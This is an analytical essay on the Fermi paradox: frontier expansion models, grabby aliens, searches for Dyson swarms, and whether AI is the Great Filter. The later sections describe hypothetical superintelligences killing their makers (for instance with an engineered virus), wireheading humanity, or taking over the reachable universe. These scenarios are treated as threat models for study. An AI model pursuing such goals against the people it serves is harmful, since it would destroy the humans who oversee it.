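In Hanson's model, settlers land at a star, build up an industry, and launch "seeds" toward stars further out. Whoever lands first keeps the star. If the settlers' values vary and nobody controls them all, some will stay to enjoy what they have and others will leave early. The descendants of those who leave early reach the next stars first. After many generations, everyone at the front descends from settlers who behaved in ways that kept their lineage there.

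The front moves at the highest average speed that a lineage can keep up without dying out. Let G be the number of surviving seeds per colony:

G = R/(C × A)

Here R is the amount of resources the colony can use, C is the amount each seed requires, and A is the number of seeds that must set out for one to arrive. At the leading edge, G is exactly 1, so a colony may launch a trillion seeds of which only one founds a new colony. If more survived, a lineage could leave sooner with fewer seeds and overtake the others. Tough seeds are therefore very valuable. In the model, a million seeds that are twice as penetrating are worth as much as a trillion ordinary ones.

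Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks. Settlers who fall behind hurry to catch up and ignore resources that would take too long to benefit them, such as most of a star's light. A region the wave has crossed could therefore look almost untouched. He concedes that slower settlers might come later for what remains, although a second wave from the same origin moving at less than 79% of the first wave's speed would reach less than half the volume.

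This selection needs variation, and it may take a long time. Suppose a lineage that travels *s* times as fast as its neighbours starts at one point on the edge of a flat disc of settled stars. It has to spread sideways as well as outward. By the time the disc's radius has grown by a factor *g*, the new lineage holds a share of the edge equal to

(1/π) × √(s² − 1) × ln g

If the disc grows a thousandfold, a lineage that spreads 10% faster takes the whole edge, but one that spreads 1% faster takes only about 31% of it.

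A founder with stable goals could slow the process further. It could have its probes check their goals against the original, leaving little variation for selection to act on. It could also send them at close to the highest practical speed from the start, so that no variant could gain much by being faster, and it could reduce the number of generations. *Space races* contrasts Hanson's many short hops with Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, in which probes fly directly from home to their target galaxies. But it warns that the direct plan is not optimized for speed, so competition within a civilization might still change the strategy. In Hanson's (2008) *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, the outcome also depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

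None of this helps against settlers from elsewhere. Reflective Disequilibrium (2012) imagines a contest between the Eudaimonians, who fill star systems with happy people, and the Locusts, who want only to expand as fast as possible. If the Locusts travel at almost the speed of light and the Eudaimonians 1% slower, the border between them would lie very nearly halfway. The Locusts could get behind the Eudaimonians only at 99 times the distance between the two homes. If they started a billion light years apart, that point would be far beyond either's reach, so the Eudaimonians would lose little. If they started 100 million light years apart, the Locusts would eventually surround them.

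Patient settlers could also spread as fast as Locusts at the frontier and pursue their real goal behind it, if spreading that fast left enough matter to use. The cube-maker would postpone making cubes to do this, but the discounter would not accept the delay.

### When commitment lapses

Selection works only if settlers pass on their drive to expand. Landis (1998), in *The Fermi Paradox*, assumes that they often don't. In his model, a civilization can reach only the N nearest suitable stars, and each colony develops its own culture because messages from its parent take years. With probability P, a colony settles every empty star within range, and otherwise it settles none.

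Physicists call this a percolation problem, after the way liquid seeps through porous rock, and the outcome depends on whether P exceeds a critical value. In the version printed in NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), Landis simulates a cubic grid in which each star has six neighbours, and the critical value is about 0.311. If P is below that value, settlement always stops after a finite number of colonies. If P is above it, settlement continues indefinitely but leaves small pockets of empty stars, surrounded by colonies that did not send out settlers. Near the critical value, settled and empty regions can both be of any size. Landis counts five suitable stars within 30 light years of the Sun and guesses that P is one third. Those numbers would put the Galaxy near the critical value, and we might be living in a large empty region.

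Landis admits that there is no reliable way to estimate P, the probability that a colony founds others, and his result is sensitive to it. A star on his grid stays empty if all six of its neighbours are colonies that stayed home. The probability of this is (1 − P)⁶, which is about 1.6% if P is 50% but one in a million if P is 90%. Thomas Hair and Andrew Hedman later tested the idea by simulating the spread of a civilization. Centauri Dreams (2012) reports that their largest void was only about 30 light years across, which does not support the suggestion that we live in a big one.

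The model suits a superintelligence even less well. A machine that can send probes to other galaxies has no need to stop at the nearest five stars, and the cube-maker's copies would keep its goal, so P would be close to 1. Landis does point out that a self-replicating probe is likely to be much more complicated than an ordinary one, as a car factory is more complicated than a car. An agent that wants as much information as possible within a fixed time should therefore stop copying after a few generations and have its factories build simple observers instead, so it might spread widely without filling the regions it reaches.

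The physicist Claudius Gros, in *Expanding Advanced Civilizations in the Universe*, lets civilizations change their minds in both directions. E is the number of expanding civilizations per galaxy and S the number of stagnant ones, with each colony counted separately:

dE/dt = (g − e_E − c_E)E + c_S S + b_E

dS/dt = c_E E − (e_S + c_S)S + b_S

Here *g* is the rate at which an expanding civilization founds colonies, the *e* terms are rates of extinction, and the *b* terms are rates at which new civilizations arise. Expanders lapse into stagnation at the rate c_E, and stagnant civilizations revive at the rate c_S. The population settles down instead of exploding if

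g − e_E < c_E × e_S/(e_S + c_S)

The fraction on the right is the chance that a stagnant civilization dies before it revives. Suppose an expanding civilization gains one colony every 100,000 years, after allowing for extinctions, and half of all stagnant civilizations eventually revive. The spread then stops only if expanding civilizations lapse into stagnation within 50,000 years on average. If stagnant civilizations never died out, no rate of lapsing would stop it.

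Gros concludes that a galaxy could contain a large and stable population of civilizations, some of them expanding at any given time. He allows for a few that remain committed to expansion forever, but says they would add colonies only at a steady rate, because their colonies would not inherit the commitment. That assumption is plausible for human societies, which change a great deal in a few thousand years, but it seems wrong for machines that copy their goals exactly. One such lineage would grow exponentially at first, and the population would never reach a steady state.

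Advanced AIs might also have their own reason to stop expanding. *Why don't we see robotic civilizations rapidly expanding across the universe?* (Williams, 2023) reports the mathematician Daniel Vallstrom's argument that they would gain less and less from additional material, and so might have no incentive to settle a whole galaxy. That could well be true of the guardian, but the cube-maker values its last galaxy as much as its first. Landis complained that most explanations of the silence require every civilization to have the same motives for an extremely long time, and this objection applies to Vallstrom's argument too.

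### The grabby aliens model

If a few exceptions are enough to fill the universe, it matters how common they are. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) try to estimate this without knowing what any civilization wants. They call a civilization "grabby" if it expands at a steady speed, visibly changes the regions it controls, and lasts until another grabby civilization displaces it.

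Hanson and colleagues start from the observation that humanity seems to have arrived early. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some of them roughly two thousand times longer. Evolution may also have needed several "hard steps", each of which would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. In that case, the chance of completing all *n* steps within a time T is proportional to Tⁿ. With six steps, a planet that lasts twice as long has 64 times the chance, so most advanced life should appear on long-lived planets in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues explain our early arrival by arguing that if grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, any civilization that arises in empty space has to do so before then.

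The first of the model's three parameters is the power *n*. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after the Earth became habitable, and complex life has about 1.1 billion years left. In a window of 5.4 billion years with *e* hard steps, each of these gaps should average 5.4/(e + 1) billion years, which gives estimates of 12.5 and 3.9 steps. After considering several corrections, Hanson and colleagues use 6 as a middle value for *n* and treat anything from 3 to 12 as plausible.

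The second parameter, *k*, determines how often grabby civilizations arise. In each region of roughly galactic size, the chance that one has arisen by time *t* is (t/k)ⁿ, unless another civilization has already taken the region. To fit *k*, Hanson and colleagues assume that our date is typical of the dates at which grabby civilizations begin. They think this works even if we never become grabby, just as a person on a strange planet could judge its gravity from how high they could jump, even if they never jumped.

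The third is the speed of expansion. The model implies that grabby civilizations already control a large part of the universe, yet astronomers see none. If they expanded slowly, many would look enormous in our sky. If they expand at more than about three quarters of the speed of light, they arrive soon after they become visible. Ignoring the expansion of space, a civilization that starts a billion light years away would be visible for a billion years before it arrives if it spreads at half the speed of light, but for only 111 million years at 90% of the speed of light. Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilizations must expand fast, because observers like us can no longer arise in most places from which those civilizations would be visible.

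With these fits, grabby civilizations now control 40 to 50% of the universe's volume, and we could meet them in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. At the galaxy density Hanson and colleagues use, this puts their origins between about 370 million and 2.5 billion light years apart.

For the cube-maker, such neighbours would matter far more than dark energy. Even 30 million galaxies are less than 0.2% of the 20 billion that Ord counts within reach. Neighbours would also increase the loss from delay. An agent that waited a million years would lose 0.02% of its territory if it had no rivals, but about 0.8% if rivals 370 million light years away sent out probes at almost the speed of light.

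The assumption about visibility seems the most vulnerable. Hanson and colleagues defend it by noting that harnessing resources usually changes how a place looks. Yet in Hanson's 1998 model, the region behind the front looks nearly natural. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* objects that expansion might be quiet, but argues that Hanson and colleagues' model would still limit how densely expanding civilizations are spaced. That follows only if quiet settlers also prevent new civilizations from arising. If they leave inhabited planets alone, there is no deadline to explain our early date, and we can infer nothing from seeming to live outside anyone's territory.

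Hanson and colleagues consider a milder version, in which the changes are subtle and astronomers have missed them. The speed of expansion could then be lower, and the sky should contain many long circular arcs where altered regions meet unaltered ones.

There is also an alternative to the deadline argument. Flares and the early loss of atmospheres might make almost all planets of small, long-lived stars uninhabitable, in which case we would not be so early. Hanson and colleagues reply that this assumes advanced life must arise much as it did on Earth, whereas ocean worlds, for example, would escape most of these problems. With only one known example of advanced life, it is hard to say who is right.

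### What a distant rival would look like

Hanson and colleagues built on the work of the physicist S. Jay Olson, who models civilizations that expand from galaxy to galaxy. He argues that any civilization able to use a whole galaxy could also reach others, so astronomers are more likely to find a large block of altered galaxies than a single one. The species that began the expansion may not have wanted it. Olson (2017) notes in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* that even if most alien species renounced worldly gain, a carelessly designed superintelligence could produce one of the largest observable phenomena in the universe.

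Olson asks what a young civilization could still claim if it saw such a rival just as its own probes were leaving. He assumes that both expand at the same fraction of the speed of light and that each keeps what it reaches first. By the time light from the rival's starting point arrives, the rival's front has already covered that same fraction of the distance. If the rival began 3 billion light years away and expands at 90% of the speed of light, only 300 million light years remain between them, and the two will meet halfway across that gap.

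In three dimensions, the border is a hyperboloid, a curved sheet that bends around the younger civilization. By Olson's formula for the enclosed volume, the younger civilization in this example would get about 35% of the volume it could have taken without a rival if both expanded at half the speed of light, but only about 6% at 90% of the speed of light. It would gain the most volume if the highest practical speed for both were about 74% of the speed of light, since above that the rival's head start outweighs the gain in range. With two visible rivals at the same distance, 90 degrees apart in the sky, any speed above 76% of the speed of light would leave the younger civilization enclosed in every direction.

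If rivals expand at high speed, an agent that might want to expand would need to survey for them sooner, because the remaining territory shrinks quickly. But the survey would be less useful, because by the time the agent can see a rival, that rival has already taken most of what the agent might have wanted.

### Which motives leave traces

Nearly all the energy a civilization uses ends up as heat, which it has to radiate away. A swarm of machines at room temperature glows most strongly at a wavelength of about 10 micrometres, in the mid-infrared, where most stars are faint. Astronomers can therefore look for stars or galaxies that give off less visible light and more infrared than expected. A civilization that uses the energy of a whole galaxy is called Kardashev Type III.

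The cube-maker would be easy to see while it was working. Stars contain very little titanium, so it would probably try to make more by fusing hydrogen and helium. Turning the whole Sun into titanium would release about 20 times as much energy as the Sun will emit in the next 5 billion years. But a finished galaxy of cold cubes would be dark, and astronomers might never catalogue it.

The discounter would also use up the stars of its own galaxy. The other two agents might do almost nothing that a telescope could detect. The guardian might send a few sentries, and the knowledge-seeker might scatter small observers or leave archives, as Ivliev expects of quiet civilizations. The knowledge-seeker would become visible only if it built telescopes large enough to block much of a star's light. A civilization saving its matter for a colder universe would have reason to waste as little heat as possible.

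### What the searches have found

Hanson's 1998 paper cites a survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars, which found that the matter around each star intercepts less than 1% of the star's light. A radio search of 209 such stars detected no transmitter as powerful as the Arecibo radar. These results count against large-scale industry and powerful radio broadcasts around nearby stars, but the samples are tiny compared with the number of stars in the Galaxy.

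The largest search for galaxy-wide civilizations is the G-HAT survey, which Roger Griffith, Jason Wright and colleagues published in 2015. They examined about 100,000 galaxies in data from NASA's WISE satellite, which mapped the sky in the infrared. None appeared to be turning more than 85% of its starlight into mid-infrared radiation. Only 50 were bright enough in the infrared that they could be converting more than half, and dust heated by newborn stars can also make a galaxy that bright. The survey would have missed a civilization that used a tenth of its galaxy's light.

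This result is stronger evidence against discounters than against cube-makers. Discounters stay in their own galaxies, so each galaxy is roughly a separate test. Finding none in 100,000 suggests, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 3 in 100,000 galaxies contain a discounter using more than 85% of the starlight. Fast cube-makers would occupy whole blocks of neighbouring galaxies, so 100,000 galaxies in our part of the universe might amount to a single test. We would also expect to find no fast cube-makers nearby even if they existed elsewhere, because if one had started near us long ago, we would probably not be here to look.

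Recent searches of individual stars have used far larger samples. In *Project Hephaistos II* (2024), Matías Suazo and colleagues combined WISE data with the Gaia and 2MASS catalogues to search about 5 million stars for the infrared glow of a partial Dyson swarm. After rejecting nebulae, young stars and other natural sources, they had seven candidates, all red dwarfs. Tongtian Ren, Michael Garrett and Andrew Siemion then found radio sources close to three of the seven, which suggests that dusty galaxies far behind the stars are producing the infrared. In 2025 they published sharper radio images showing that one of these sources is the active core of a distant galaxy.

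Gabriella Contardo and David Hogg (2024) trained machine-learning models to predict the infrared brightness of about 4.9 million stars broadly similar to the Sun, and found 53 that were much brighter than predicted. Debris from colliding planets could explain such an excess. Nobody has confirmed a swarm in either sample. Both searches were designed to find large excesses, so they provide little evidence about whether any civilization uses a millionth of its star's light. Even that fraction would be tens of millions of times as much power as humanity uses.

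Searches for artefacts come closer to testing the quiet motives. In 2025, Beatriz Villarroel and colleagues reported brief, star-like flashes on photographic plates taken in the 1950s, before the first satellite was launched. Some of the flashes lay in lines, and fewer than expected fell within the Earth's shadow, as would happen if objects in orbit were reflecting sunlight. Flaws in the plates are a simpler explanation, and other astronomers have disputed the analysis. In December 2025, the Breakthrough Listen project pointed the Green Bank radio telescope at 3I/ATLAS, a comet from another star system, and found no artificial signal.

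A silent probe would have passed that test. Davies and Wagner have suggested searching detailed spacecraft images of the Moon for artefacts, since the Moon has no weather to bury them. Even a complete search of those images would miss a small archive under the soil or one orbiting another star.

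## Whether artificial intelligence could be the Great Filter

Some writers suspect that artificial intelligence is the reason astronomers have found no other civilization. They suggest that intelligent species arise fairly often but soon build machines that destroy them. But such machines might well outlive their makers. A machine whose goal was to make titanium cubes would still want titanium from other stars after killing everyone on its home planet. AI can therefore explain the absence of visible civilizations only if the machines die too or have no wish to leave.

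### The argument for a filter

Hanson begins with the apparent fact that no civilization from another star has reached us or visibly changed the universe we can see. Biologists, astronomers and social scientists all have plausible accounts in which their part of the path from dead matter to such a civilization is fairly easy. Together, these accounts predict a crowded universe, so at least one of them must be wrong. If the mistake concerns an early step, such as the origin of life, humanity may have a long future, but if it concerns a step still ahead, we will almost certainly fail to expand. Our prospects are therefore worse the easier it was to get this far.

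Hanson thinks most of the filter is probably biological. He counts about nine hard biological steps and adds two others, finding the right kind of planet and not destroying ourselves. In *The Great Filter – Is it just a matter of time?*, Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026) multiply the chances of passing each step. If each of the eleven steps succeeds in one case in a hundred, the chance of passing them all is 10^−22 for any one star. The observable universe has about 10^22 stars, so we would expect roughly one success, and none of the steps would have to be a universal catastrophe.

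We can't work out from the fossil record how much of the filter is behind us. Hanson illustrates why with a burglar who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, so the burglar nearly always fails. In the rare cases where all five open in time, the fourth and fifth locks average about 0.24 hours each, even though the fifth is ten times as hard as the fourth. Similarly, a step that our ancestors completed in 300 million years might usually take 30 billion.

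Bostrom (2008) concludes in *Where Are They?* that we should hope to find no life on Mars. If life had started independently on two planets in one solar system, it would probably start easily elsewhere, and the filter would be less likely to lie in our distant past. Fossils of a complex animal would be much worse news than bacteria, because they would rule out more early steps as the filter. He thinks the change from simple cells to complex ones is a good candidate for a past filter, since it took about 1.8 billion years and, as far as anyone knows, happened only once.

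Bostrom also explains that a future filter would have to stop virtually every civilization permanently. A species whose civilization collapsed a thousand times, and took ten thousand years to recover each time, would lose only 10 million years, which is little when some planets are billions of years older than the Earth. Asteroids are a poor candidate because some civilizations would, by luck, avoid a catastrophic impact. A better candidate is a technology that nearly all advanced civilizations discover and that nearly always destroys them. Bostrom lists a superintelligence with destructive goals among the threats to humanity, but he does not claim that it is the filter.

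### Garrett's short-lived civilizations

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, Garrett (2024) argues that AI could be the Great Filter because it advances much faster than spaceflight. Programmers can improve software without facing the physical obstacles that slow rocket engineers, so a typical species would build a superintelligence while it still lived on one planet, where a single disaster could end it. A species with several settled planets could learn from a disaster on one of them, or test dangerous systems far from most of its people. Garrett expects few species to get that far and estimates that a technical civilization lasts only 100 to 200 years.

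He puts this estimate into the Drake equation, which gives the number N of civilizations in our Galaxy that are sending out radio signals at any one time:

N = R∗ × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_t × L

The first three factors are the rate at which stars form, the fraction of stars with planets, and the number of suitable planets around each of those stars. Their product is about 0.1 a year. The next three are the fractions of suitable planets that develop life, intelligence and technology. Garrett uses an optimistic value of 0.1 for their product. Multiplying these by L, the lifetime of a civilization in years, gives N = 0.01L. If civilizations last 100 to 200 years, only one or two would be transmitting now, and we could easily have missed them.

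This explains why radio astronomers have heard nothing, but not why nobody has arrived. By Garrett's figures, a new civilization appears in our Galaxy every hundred years, which would make 100 million over 10 billion years. Unlike radio signals, self-replicating probes could remain here long after the civilization that sent them had disappeared, so Garrett would need all 100 million to have ended without launching a successful probe. He mentions that biologists often prefer values many orders of magnitude below 0.1 for the fractions involving life, but then N would be tiny even if civilizations lasted for millions of years.

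Garrett describes two kinds of disaster. In one, rival groups give AI control of weapons before it becomes superintelligent, and a conflict escalates into a nuclear war that destroys people and machines together. In the other, a superintelligence kills its makers, perhaps by releasing an engineered virus, which would not harm the machine. Garrett accepts that machine civilizations would be especially well suited to space and might spread throughout the Galaxy. He takes the absence of civilizations that use the energy of whole stars or galaxies as further support for a filter. But that absence counts against his second kind of disaster, because the surviving machines could build such a civilization.

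Only the war could plausibly be the filter, and it would have to kill everyone nearly every time. This is hard to believe, because different species would probably invent things in different orders, and some would have a single government or settlements on other planets before they had AI weapons. A war that left a few survivors would only delay expansion. Astronomers may eventually be able to test the idea. Wilman and colleagues point out that if the filter comes just after our own stage, we should find many planets with signs of life and few or none with signs of technology.

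Garrett recommends strict global regulation of AI and faster progress toward living on other planets. These may be good ideas, but they are more likely to work if he is wrong that AI is the filter. Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, has observed that if almost every civilization fails, our adopting a plan is evidence that it doesn't work, since others would have thought of it too. Many of Garrett's 100 million species would surely have considered regulation.

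### The reply from expansion

Hanson answered the AI theory in a parenthesis on his blog long before Garrett's paper, saying that the disaster ahead of us cannot be an unfriendly super-AI "because that should be visible". The forum post *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (the initials stand for "unfriendly AI") turns this remark into an argument, which has three premises:

1. An AI that destroyed its makers would itself expand.
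2. We would see its expansion, or it would reach us.
3. Neither has happened.

AI has therefore not destroyed many civilizations within range, so it cannot be the main reason for the silence. In Hanson's terms, an AI that kills its makers and then fills a galaxy has passed through the filter, because it is itself a lasting, expanding civilization.

The first premise, a claim about motives, holds for the cube-maker. It also holds for the discounter, which would spread only through its own galaxy but would have reached us if it had started in ours early enough. It is less secure for a knowledge-seeker, which might find all the surprise or puzzles it wanted at home. A guardian would not deliberately destroy the inhabitants it protects, but an agent intended as a guardian might do so by mistake.

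A commenter on the post imagines designers telling a machine to make everyone on Earth as happy as possible for as long as the Sun lasts. The machine might wire everyone's brain for constant pleasure, find a way to blow up the Sun, and shut itself down. Astronomers elsewhere would see just another exploding star. Another commenter replies that a machine trying to maximize its chance of success would also send out probes, in case the Sun had not been properly destroyed or aliens rebuilt it. The same reasoning kept Bostrom's agent checking its 32 paperclips. The guardian had a good reason not to send probes, since a faulty one might come back and harm the people at home, but this machine would have nobody left at home to protect.

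A designer could avoid the second commenter's conclusion by building a machine that stops once success is likely enough. Such a machine could destroy its makers and then do nothing, so the first premise is not true of every superintelligence. But the AI theory requires much more than a few such machines.

### One exception is enough

The astronomer Michael Hart in 1975 and Frank Tipler in 1980 argued that the absence of visitors is strong evidence against the existence of other civilizations, because it takes only one expanding civilization to fill a galaxy. Bostrom compares this to the single match that starts a fire. The same point applies to machines. If each of N superintelligences independently has a probability *p* of expanding, the probability that none of them expands is

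(1 − p)^N

For a million superintelligences, this gives:

| Chance that each one expands | Chance that none expands |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 10^−4365 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.005% |
| 7 in 10 million | 50% |
| 1 in 10 million | 90% |

For there to be at least even odds that none of a million civilizations expanded, each one's chance of expanding would have to be below about 7 × 10^−7. For the 100 million civilizations implied by Garrett's figures, the limit would be about 7 × 10^−9.

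Hanson uses similar reasoning against the idea that civilizations outgrow the wish to expand. Carl Sagan and William Newman thought that any species that survived its own weapons would have lost its aggression and territorial instincts. Hanson replies that this might be true of many species, but that it could explain much of the filter only if it were true of nearly all of them, and that Sagan and Newman gave no reason to expect this. A commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* notes that the AI theory has the same problem, because it requires every machine civilization, instead of every biological one, to stay home.

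Machines may be somewhat more likely than people to stay on their home planet. Bostrom points out that a civilization content with one planet might decide to expand after a hundred years, or fifty thousand. Each generation of a human society could make that choice anew, while a machine that preserved its goals might decide only once. This would leave fewer chances for an exception, but if there were a million such machines, each would still make its own decision about whether to expand.

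### A reason they would all share

The table is based on the assumption that the machines decide independently. If something about superintelligence itself gave all of them the same reason to stay home, a larger number of machines would not make it more likely that at least one would leave.

Let *m* be the probability that such a reason exists and that every superintelligence therefore stays home. Compare two explanations of the silence. One is an early filter, under which almost no species reaches our stage, so an empty sky is practically certain. The other is an AI filter, under which many species reach our stage and then build machines that destroy them. In that case the sky is empty with probability *m*, since without a shared reason at least one machine would almost certainly have expanded. If the two explanations start out equally likely, the probability of an AI filter after seeing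 an empty sky is

m/(1 + m)

This probability is 9% if *m* is 0.1 and 33% if *m* is 0.5. It only reaches 50%, where it started, if *m* is 1. An empty sky cannot make an AI filter more likely relative to an early filter, because the sky is at least as likely to be empty if the filter is early.

If all superintelligences stay home, AI is the Great Filter only if their reason for staying is specific to machines. If dust destroys all probes, or no machine can copy itself after a long journey, no other civilization can spread either, and the filter is the difficulty of space travel. One possible reason specific to machines is that they all learn to control their own reward signals and lose interest in everything else, although such a machine might still want to protect its supply of reward for as long as possible, which could require resources from other stars. Another, suggested by Popov, is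 that a rational AI would see no point in settling the Galaxy, but Ivliev doubts that every AI would reject even small probes.

A third candidate is fear of older machines. In the comments on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, one reader describes a game with 100 players in separate rooms. Each player chooses to expand or hide without knowing which of them is the most powerful. If the most powerful player expands, it gets a large prize and the others get nothing. If it hides, everyone who hid gets a small prize and everyone who expanded gets nothing.

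Suppose the large prize is worth A and the small one B. A player who expects all the others to hide is certain to get B by hiding and has a 1 in 100 chance of getting A by expanding, so hiding is better if A is less than 100 times B. A player who expects the others to expand can win only by being the most powerful, and would then rather have A than B. So the players might all hide or all expand, depending on what they expect of each other. The cube-maker would probably expand in either case, because a galaxy is worth billions of times as much to it as a single star. An agent that cared mostly about survival might hide.

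The game makes universal hiding possible among cautious agents, but it gives biological civilizations the same reason to hide. It also assumes that the agents believe in one another, and a machine that concluded from a silent sky that it was alone would have nobody to hide from. No one knows how to measure *m*, but the reason would have to apply without exception, for billions of years, to machines that unrelated species had built for different purposes, so a value well below 0.1 seems reasonable.

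### What an observer could have seen

The silence may be weaker evidence about superintelligences than it appears, because nobody would be here to notice if one had already used up the Earth. In the same way, we can't conclude that giant asteroids never wipe out civilizations just because none has wiped out ours.

This matters most if machines expand at nearly the speed of light. Consider the expanders that started T years ago at places close enough for their light to have reached us by now. The light has spread over a sphere with a radius of T light years. If they travel at a fraction β of the speed of light, they have reached everything within a sphere of radius βT. The volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius, so the share of these expanders that have already arrived here is β³. At half the speed of light, that is only 12.5%, and we should be able to see the other 87.5% approaching.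 At 99% of the speed of light, about 97% have arrived and only 3% can be seen on their way. (This ignores the expansion of space.)

Suppose intelligent life is common enough that we would expect ten expanders to have started within range. The chance that a surviving observer sees none of them is about 0.016% if they travel at half the speed of light, but 74% if they travel at 99% of it. At the higher speed, an empty sky would be very weak evidence against them.

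We can add this to the earlier calculation. Take *m* as 0.1, so that before looking at the sky there is a 50% chance of an early filter, a 5% chance that superintelligences are common and all stay home, and a 45% chance that they are common and some expand at 99% of the speed of light. The probabilities change as follows:

| Explanation | Before looking | After silence, ignoring selection | After silence, allowing for selection |
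|---|---|---|---|
| Early filter | 50% | 90.9% | 56.5% |
| Common superintelligences that all stay home | 5% | 9.1% | 5.7% |
| Common superintelligences, some of which expand | 45% | almost 0% | 37.8% |

Allowing for selection makes it much more likely that dangerous machines are common. But it makes it slightly less likely that they are the Great Filter, because the machines we could have failed to notice are the ones that expand.

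The commenter who proposed this explanation estimated that a civilization builds a superintelligence less than 200 years after becoming detectable across interstellar distances. If its machines then crossed the Galaxy at 99.9% of the speed of light, they would arrive at most about 100 years after the light from their departure. A planet like ours would have only a few hundred years to detect the civilization before they arrived.

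Another commenter objected that fast expansion still doesn't explain why we exist. If many civilizations had expanded this way, they would have taken most of the habitable planets long ago. Nearly all observers who saw an empty sky would have lived much earlier in the universe's history, before the expanders had spread. In the example, the chance that none of the ten expected expanders had reached the Earth by now is about 1 in 16,000. The last column of the table omits this probability because the column is calculated assuming that we survived.

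Whether we should take it for granted depends on how to reason from the fact that we exist, and researchers disagree about how to do that. The grabby aliens model assumes that we are typical of civilizations that arise before expanders fill the universe. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* notes that earlier studies of expanding civilizations used at least three different rules for this reasoning.

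### Counting observers

Katja Grace applied two of these rules to the Great Filter in her honours thesis, which *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future* summarizes. The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) makes a possible world more probable in proportion to the number of people in it you could be. The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) instead uses the fraction of people you could be, out of everyone in the world or a narrower group called the reference class.

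Suppose two possible worlds seem equally likely at first. In one, the filter is early, and a single civilization reaches our stage and goes on to expand. In the other, the filter is late, and a million civilizations reach our stage, each with a one in a million chance of expanding. An empty sky is quite likely in both. But the second world has a million times as many people in our position, so according to the self-indication assumption (SIA) it is a million times as probable. We should then be almost certain that something ahead of us stops nearly every civilization.

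*SIA says AI is no big threat* argues that the self-indication assumption (SIA) makes a takeover by an expanding AI very unlikely, whether the AI is friendly or not. An AI could take over the reachable universe from here only if our star were the first in our past light cone to produce one, since otherwise our region would already look different. In that case, the whole filter would be behind us and few others would be in our position, but SIA favors hypotheses in which many observers are in our position.

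But the title overstates the argument, which covers only an AI that expands. If AI ends civilizations and then does not expand, there could be a million civilizations at our stage, and SIA would favor this possibility as much as any other late filter. With *m* at 0.1, taking the empty sky into account lowered the probability of the AI filter from 50% to 9%. With a million times as many people in our position, SIA would multiply the odds of the AI filter by a million, making it 99.999% likely compared with an early filter. Nuclear war, failed probes and every other late filter would remain possible alternatives, but SIA would give us no reason to think AI harmless.

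Under SSA, whether we should expect an AI explosion depends on whether AIs belong to the reference class. If they do, an explosion would create so many future observers that we would be very unlikely to find ourselves among the few who came before it, so we should not expect one. If they don't, an AI that replaced humanity would leave few people after us, which would make our position more typical, so we should expect an explosion. It seems odd for a forecast about AI to depend so heavily on the choice of reference class.

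*SIA wont doom you* objects that the SIA version of the argument leaves out time. We know roughly how old the Galaxy is, and the silence shows only that nobody has reached us so far. If planets became safe enough for intelligent life only recently, for example, many civilizations could be at our stage and none far enough ahead to have reached us, even without a disaster to stop them. Another critic raised an objection in *Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* but later decided that the argument works.

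SIA also has consequences that few people accept. It favors any theory with enough people like us in it, including one where every solar system has had a long series of civilizations. A commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* applies SIA to computer simulations. Suppose there is a one in a million chance that simulated people outnumber real ones by a billion to one. Under SIA, we would then be about a thousand times as likely to be simulated as not. Whoever ran the simulation would presumably have survived the invention of powerful computers, so we could no longer conclude that almost nobody survives it. Since SIA leads so easily to extreme results, relying on it for a forecast about AI seems unwise.

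### Silence without a special filter

The calculations so far have compared a few simple possibilities. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argue that the silence hardly needs explaining once we account for how much we don't know. They suggest over 200 orders of magnitude of uncertainty about how often life begins, according to *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*. People usually estimate the number of civilizations by multiplying a single best guess for each factor in the Drake equation, which hides the possibility that one factor is extremely small.

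Suppose, for example, that life starts on a fraction 10^−x of suitable planets, where every value of *x* from 0 to 200 is equally likely, and that there are 10^22 such planets. The average number of planets with life is then about 2 × 10^19, which makes an empty sky seem very surprising. But this average comes almost entirely from the few cases where *x* is small. There is an 89% chance (178/200) that *x* is more than 22, in which case we should expect fewer than one planet with life, so we would probably be alone despite the high average.

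The silence is then very weak evidence about AI. Even without any danger ahead of us, the chance of an empty sky would be at least 89%, so a late filter that guaranteed an empty sky would make one at most about 1.12 times as likely. Someone who gave a late filter a probability of 20% before looking at the sky should raise it to about 22%. AI would account for only part of that 22%, since there are many other possible late filters.

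New evidence could shrink the range of 200 orders of magnitude. Most of it could disappear if a biologist discovered an easy route from simple chemicals to living cells, or if life turned out to have originated separately on Mars. The silence would then need another explanation, which could still be a later biological step, such as the appearance of complex cells. Followers of SIA would reject the argument even without such evidence, because our existence would give them overwhelming reason to dismiss the possibility that life is extremely rare, however uncertain the chemistry is. For everyone else, the argument seems the best answer to the puzzle, since it requires no claim about the motives of machines nobody has observed.

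### Machines that stop when their makers die

Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, proposes that the filter is a falling birth rate. Women had an average of 5.3 children in 1963 and 2.2 in 2023, barely above the 2.1 needed to keep the population steady. Dougan projects that the figure will eventually settle near 1.35, which would leave about 10 million people by around 2550 and 10,000 by around 3000. He suggests that other intelligent species would also come to prefer small families once they had medicine, contraception and comfortable lives.

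He sees that machines could continue the expansion without their makers, and asks why we don't see them settling the Galaxy. He answers that machines never become conscious, so they remain tools and stop operating when the last of their makers dies and nobody needs them. He treats the fact that we don't see machines spreading as evidence that they will not become conscious.

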